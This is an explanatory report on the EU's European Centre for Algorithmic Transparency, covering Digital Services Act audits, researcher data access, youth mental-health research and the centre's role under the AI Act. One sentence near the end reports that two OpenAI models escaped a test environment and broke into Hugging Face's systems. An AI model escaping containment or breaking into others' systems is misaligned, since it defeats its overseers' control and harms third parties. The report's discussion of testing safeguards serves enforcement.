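Under Article 37 of the DSA, each very large service pays for its own yearly audit. The auditor must not have done related consulting work for the company in the previous 12 months, and its fee must not depend on the result. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. In the last two cases, it recommends changes, and the company has a month to say how it will respond.

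Solarova and colleagues examined four audit reports from the first round, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and its competitor KPMG audited TikTok. The table shows how the auditors approached three rules that are hard to check without testing an algorithm.

| Rule | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how the feed ranks content | Compared results before and after a change of settings, but did not measure the effect | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
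| No advertising to minors based on profiling | Reported that YouTube sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users state | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because of the Commission's open case |
| No advertising targeted with sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Pointed to the advertisers' contractual responsibility | Tested a filter that blocks forbidden keywords |

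The checks on advertising would not catch a system that reaches the same people indirectly, for instance by targeting those who watch videos about an illness. Similarly, the checks on ranking options could miss a button that is easy to find but does almost nothing.

TikTok fared worst where KPMG admitted what it could not establish, while EY's positive conclusions came with vaguer assurances. This gives auditors an incentive to be vague, especially as the platforms choose and pay them. Meßmer and Degeling had warned in 2023 of "audit-washing", in which a company uses a weak audit to make its practices look legitimate. However, Solarova and colleagues could read only the public versions of the reports. The confidential annexes may describe better tests, and later audits may have improved.

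They propose adding sock-puppet tests to the traditional audit as a remedy. In their example, one set of accounts has ages from 14 to 17 and another has ages from 18 to 25, and both sets have the same mix of interests. The accounts are active on the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days, and the auditor counts the advertisements that match each account's interests. If the minors' accounts do not receive significantly fewer matching advertisements than the adults' accounts, the auditor concludes that the platform is profiling minors.

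This would improve on reading the platform's policies because it tests what the platform does, but the last step is unsound. A small or noisy test will often find no significant difference even where there is one, so a careless auditor could find almost any platform guilty. The platform may also show an advertisement for gym clothes after a gym video because of the video, without using a profile of the viewer. A better test would pair each young account with another of the same age but different interests, show both the same videos, and compare the advertisements that immediately follow. Even that would miss children who lie about their age. Solarova and colleagues acknowledge more general problems, including simplistic scripts and results that other researchers have struggled to reproduce.

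The audit rules leave a lot to judgement because they require evidence that is relevant, sufficient and reliable but do not specify what would be enough for a recommender system. Pena Fernández lists independent audits among the subjects of delegated acts that the centre has supported, so the centre had some part in these rules, though not necessarily in the wording on evidence.

### Researchers' access to platform data

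Article 40 gives outside researchers two ways to get data. Article 40(12) requires very large services to let qualifying researchers use data that is already public on their sites. X was fined partly for obstructing this access. Article 40(4) lets researchers request data that is not public, such as records of what a feed recommended, to study systemic risks.

To get non-public data, researchers apply to a national regulator, often Ireland's, because many of the largest platforms have their EU headquarters there. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds them and show that they can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves the project, it sends the request to the platform. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets.

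The Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025 and they took effect that October, so research using this route is still new. The centre helped draft the rules but does not approve applications. It also trains researchers. At RecSys, the main conference on recommender systems, its staff and a DG CONNECT official gave a four-hour tutorial in September 2025 that included practice in writing a data request, according to ECAT (2025).

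If the system works, platform records could correct the main weakness of studies like the one in Dublin by showing how many 16-year-olds have feeds that fill with a certain kind of video. A test account can only show that a feed can fill this way.

### The centre's own research

By March 2025 the centre had 68 peer-reviewed publications, including its work on AI, according to Pena Fernández. One of its main subjects is social media and young people's mental health. *Social Media Use and adolescents' mental health and well-being* (Sala, Porcaro and Gómez, 2024), a review of reviews by JRC researchers, draws on 24 reviews selected from 1,470 papers for relevance and quality. It concludes that the effect of social media depends on the young person, how they use it, and the platform's content and design. The earlier literature it cites suggests a small negative association between social media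 use and mental health. The paper also argues that researchers' limited access to platform data holds the field back.

A newer JRC review (Cabeza Martinez, Cortesi and Vlachos, 2026) supports their caution. It includes only studies that followed young people over time or ran experiments, 55 in all. Time spent online had mixed and often small associations with mental health. Compulsive use and harmful experiences online were more consistently associated with it, though measures of compulsive use partly overlap with distress itself. These findings give some support to the Commission's focus on addictive design and repetitive feeds in the TikTok case, since a simple limit on screen time would miss the users at greatest risk. The review does not show that any particular feature causes illness.

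The centre also consulted experts at two roundtables on minors' mental and physical health in autumn 2024. They recommended proper content moderation, robust age checks and closer cooperation between platforms and researchers, according to ECAT's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency roundtables*.

The centre's best-known technical paper, "You Don't Bring Me Flowers", is about reducing unwanted recommendations. Giovanni De Toni, a visiting scientist at the centre, wrote it with five co-authors, and it won the prize for best full paper at RecSys in 2025 (ACM RecSys, *RecSys Best Paper Awards*). It uses a statistical technique called conformal risk control to set a filter that keeps the average share of unwanted items below a chosen limit.

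The technique requires a score for how likely a user is to reject each video, and a group of *n* users whose yes-or-no reactions are known. For every possible cut-off score, the system calculates *R*, the average share of unwanted videos that would get through, and selects the most permissive cut-off for which (*n* × *R* + 1) / (*n* + 1) is no higher than the limit. The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the next user rejects everything. With 999 users and a limit of 5%, *R* can be at most about 4.9%. Filtering alone would leave users with fewer videos, so the system fills the gaps using data on what people have watched.

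In a test on data from a large video platform, the method reduced unwanted recommendations without making the rest less accurate. The guarantee applies only on average, so some users may still see far more than 5%, and it holds only if future users resemble those in the sample. The method also depends on users rejecting content that harms them, and a teenager who keeps watching videos about self-harm may never press "not interested". The result still weakens any platform's claim that it cannot act on "not interested" feedback without making the feed worse.

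ECAT announced publications in 2026 that help platforms identify risks and measures against them, and others on the opportunities social media offers young people, but its notice includes no findings. The JRC is also studying how young people use AI chatbots for emotional support and advice, and how this might affect their relationship with their parents. ECAT's *New research survey for young users of AI chatbots* (2026) invited anyone aged 13 to 25 who had used a chatbot to answer an anonymous questionnaire by 15 October. The JRC has not yet published results. Because participants volunteered and had all used chatbots, the survey can describe how some young people use them but not how common such use is.

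### The research workshops

The centre learns about outside research at its yearly workshop in Seville. The November 2025 workshop was about children and young people. ECAT's *Major platforms, minor users* (2026) reports that the centre chose 14 of 52 submissions, on topics ranging from sleep to content moderation. Local students opened the day. A participant writing in Cnam's *Towards a safer digital space for minors* contrasted this with a French regulator's conference that had given young people little chance to speak. Many of the experts called for more access to data.

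For the workshop on generative AI on 25 November 2026, the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency planned to choose up to 15 submissions and invite the people who wrote them. It expected about 90 people in total. The centre gave priority to work that used the DSA's data access rules or public databases. Topics included how AI-personalised recommendations might change the risks of a feed. By early December the centre had not published any results.

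## The centre's work under the AI Act

In his Toledo slides of May 2025, Pena Fernández presented the AI Act as the second law his unit supports. He listed scientific advice during the negotiations, technical standards, terminology and the evaluation of general-purpose AI models. He also listed support for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises those models, and for the panel of independent scientists that advises it. ECAT's public page, dated 31 August 2026, describes support only for the DSA and does not mention the AI Act.

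The European Commission entry in an OECD policy database, added only two months after the talk, also defines the centre by the DSA alone, so the centre probably did not drop the AI Act between the two dates. According to the mission statement in Pena's slides, the centre gives practical help with enforcing the DSA and does research to inform other digital policy, especially the AI Act. A page about enforcement could easily leave out the research, which is a better explanation for the difference. The division between enforcement and research has become harder to maintain since August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to investigate companies and evaluate their models.

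### Who enforces the AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks and be built into many products. An AI system is a product that people use, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. The AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most AI systems. The AI Office belongs to DG CONNECT, so the centre has the same main client under the AI Act as under the Digital Services Act.

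From 2 August 2026 the AI Office could demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

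The AI Office took about two years to reach its intended size. The Commission planned for more than 140 staff when it presented the office in May 2024, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence*. A year after the launch the office had just over 100, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*. In 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told a member of the European Parliament that it had more than 140. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, over 40 of them worked in the AI safety unit, and most of those had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

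Stan's figure for the unit that evaluates models is slightly lower, at 36. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. If none of them were already among the 140, the total would be nearly 180.

### The centre's formal role

The AI Act gives the Commission, acting through the AI Office, the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) gives the centre its formal role. Article 5 requires the office to work with other Commission departments, "notably with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency", on evaluating and testing general-purpose models and systems, and names no other partner.

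This gives the centre a recognised place but no powers of its own. The office decides what help to ask for, and the Commission can change the decision without a vote in Parliament. Pena's slides do not name any model the unit has tested.

The centre probably has no representatives on the AI Board, which coordinates the national authorities, although the European Commission's web page *European AI Office* lists them alongside those of the member states. Article 65 of the AI Act gives each member state one representative on the Board, makes the European Data Protection Supervisor an observer and lets the AI Office attend without a vote. A March 2025 version of the page described the Board and the centre as two separate partners of the office, and someone shortening that sentence could easily have merged them.

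### Standards for high-risk systems

Much of the JRC's published work on the AI Act concerns technical standards. The Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that assess loan applicants, but states them in general terms. European standards bodies are working out the details. Once the Commission has published a standard in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it can presume they meet the matching requirements.

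JRC researchers Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023) reviewed the preliminary plan for these standards in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*. They found that the standards bodies already planned to fill many of the remaining gaps. The researchers also recommended existing standards to draw on and suggested additions.

The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by Josep Soler Garrido and six co-authors, explains why the EU could not adopt existing international standards unchanged. Those standards tend to protect the organisation that uses AI, while the AI Act protects the people affected by it. A bank could manage its risk of losing money on a faulty credit model and still do nothing for applicants whom the model wrongly rejects. The brief criticises ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within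 an organisation, on these grounds, but describes some of its clauses as reusable. According to Pena's slides, his unit helped to align this standard with the Act.

The brief covers ten subjects, from risk management and data quality to human oversight and cybersecurity. In each, it calls for verifiable requirements. On human oversight, for example, a standard can prescribe how a company must choose its measures and test whether they work, since it cannot prescribe the right measure for every system.

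Soler Garrido and his co-authors also warned that drafting was behind schedule and that companies would need the standards well before August 2026, when the first high-risk rules were due to apply. The delay continued. The JRC could advise the standards committees but could not make their members agree. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, citing the late standards as one reason.

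The centre's unit probably did part of this work. Delia Fano Yela and Cecilia Panigutti, who helped write the 2023 analysis, later co-wrote the centre's guide to investigating algorithmic risks on platforms, and Pena counts standards among his unit's contributions. But the 2024 brief credits individuals rather than a unit, so the centre's exact share is unclear.

### Classifying general-purpose models

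Unlike the DSA, the AI Act uses "systemic risk" to mean a large-scale risk, for instance to public safety or fundamental rights, that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This number is fairly easy to check, but it does not directly measure what the model can do.

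To find better measures, the JRC ran an international pool of experts from September 2024 to June 2025, in close cooperation with the AI Office. In October 2025 it published six of their reports (European Commission, 2025), whose subjects include thresholds for computing power, dangerous capabilities and the use of safety benchmarks.

One report deals with the question of which models count as general-purpose at all. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose testing a model's abilities and combining the results into one measure of generality. The version presented at a machine-learning conference, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, groups these abilities into four areas:

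- attention and searching;
- understanding and composing language;
- forming concepts, learning and abstraction;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

Their test procedure rates each question by how much of each ability it requires. The result is the level of difficulty a model can handle, which is more informative than the percentage of questions it answered correctly, because a model could score 90% on an easy test and still reason poorly.

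Another problem is deciding when a company has modified someone else's model enough to create a new model and take on a provider's duties. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to decide. A regulator can compare how the two versions behave, or it can use indirect measures, such as the computing power and data used for the change. The researchers found it hard to set a threshold for either method and recommended experiments to test how well the indirect measures predict changes in behaviour.

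*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) is the report closest to the centre's DSA work. It proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model while keeping the reporting burden on companies low. Some risks grow with use. A slight political bias, for example, matters little in a model with a thousand users but could matter a great deal in one with a hundred million. The centre has faced a similar measurement problem in helping the Commission decide how platforms should count their users, although counting is harder for a model that reaches people through other companies' products.

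The JRC says the experts' work informed the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on which companies have duties as model providers. The guidelines nevertheless rely on computing power. A model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider if the change took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. These rules are cruder than the tests the experts proposed, but a company can apply them before training ends.

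Outside academics wrote these reports, and their views are not the Commission's. The JRC brought the experts together, coordinated them and edited the reports. The editors include Emilia Gómez, who also co-wrote the JRC's 2024 review of social media and adolescents' mental health. The JRC published the collection under its own name, but the centre was very likely involved, since Pena lists the evaluation of general-purpose models among his unit's research areas.

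### A chatbot inside a very large platform

The AI Act and the Digital Services Act both apply when a very large platform adds a chatbot, as X did with Grok. The Commission then has three things to examine.

| What it examines | Law | Typical question | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model behind the chatbot | AI Act | Has the provider documented the model and, if it is among the most capable, reduced its systemic risks? | AI Office |
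| The chatbot | AI Act | Do users know they are talking to a machine, and does the Act ban anything it does? | AI Office |
| The platform | DSA | Has the company assessed and reduced the risks the chatbot adds to its service? | DG CONNECT's DSA units |

The AI Act was written to spare companies from doing the same work twice. According to recital 118 in its preamble, a model or system embedded in a very large platform already comes under the DSA's rules on risk. The company is therefore presumed to have met the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. A model's ability to break into computer networks might be such a risk, since it could endanger people who never use the platform.

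The Digital Omnibus changed who supervises a platform's chatbot. Under the original Act, the AI Office could supervise a system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider had developed both. A chatbot that a platform built on another company's model would normally have been supervised by a national authority. The AI Office is now the sole AI Act supervisor of any AI system that is part of a very large platform or search engine, or is itself such a service, as ChatGPT now is, regardless of who made the model. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates this change to 2 August 2026.

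Under the Omnibus, the company's DSA risk assessment, safeguards and audit are the "first point of entry" for examining such a system. The officials who check them may ask the AI Office for its opinion, for example on whether the AI Act bans what the chatbot does. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act itself. If the company is fined under both laws for the same conduct, the authorities must ensure that the total is proportionate.

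Sharing evidence is harder because the Omnibus allows officials to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If an analyst in Seville received a platform's internal chatbot tests during a DSA case, the AI Office could not use them in its own case without the company's consent and would have to request them separately. The analyst could still use the same testing method in both cases.

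### Should the same experts work on both laws?

The best argument for sharing the centre's staff is that testing a chatbot from outside takes the same realistic scripts, repeated runs and clear definitions of harm as testing a feed. These methods would help enforce the Omnibus's new ban on systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system was not designed for this, the ban applies when such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Testers can check both conditions by trying to get around the safeguards.

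Sharing could also ease the AI Office's shortage of resources. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office had a budget of €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million that the British government's AI Security Institute started with. At least two of the office's staff had moved to the British institute that year. According to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short item on a Czech website, eight think tanks asked the Commission to increase the enforcement team from 36 to 160 people by 2030. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, also described criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

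But the centre is small, with 37 staff in 2025, and working on AI models leaves them less time for platforms. Funding is also an obstacle, because the Commission may spend the fees it collects from platforms only on DSA supervision. The Omnibus lets the AI Office recover its costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems, but this income is less predictable than a yearly fee.

The work also requires different expertise. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Experience with recommender systems would help little in judging whether another model could do the same. In the AI Office's first months, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, argued that the office needed top scientific talent and pointed out that the British institute had quickly hired people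 from leading AI companies. The office has since built a safety unit about as large as the whole transparency centre, so it has less reason to borrow staff than it had in 2024.

The centre would therefore be most useful for chatbots and other AI features inside large platforms, where its experience with feeds, minors and user data applies directly. It is already moving in this direction with its 2026 workshop on generative AI and the JRC's survey of young chatbot users. The AI Office's specialists are better placed to test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack.
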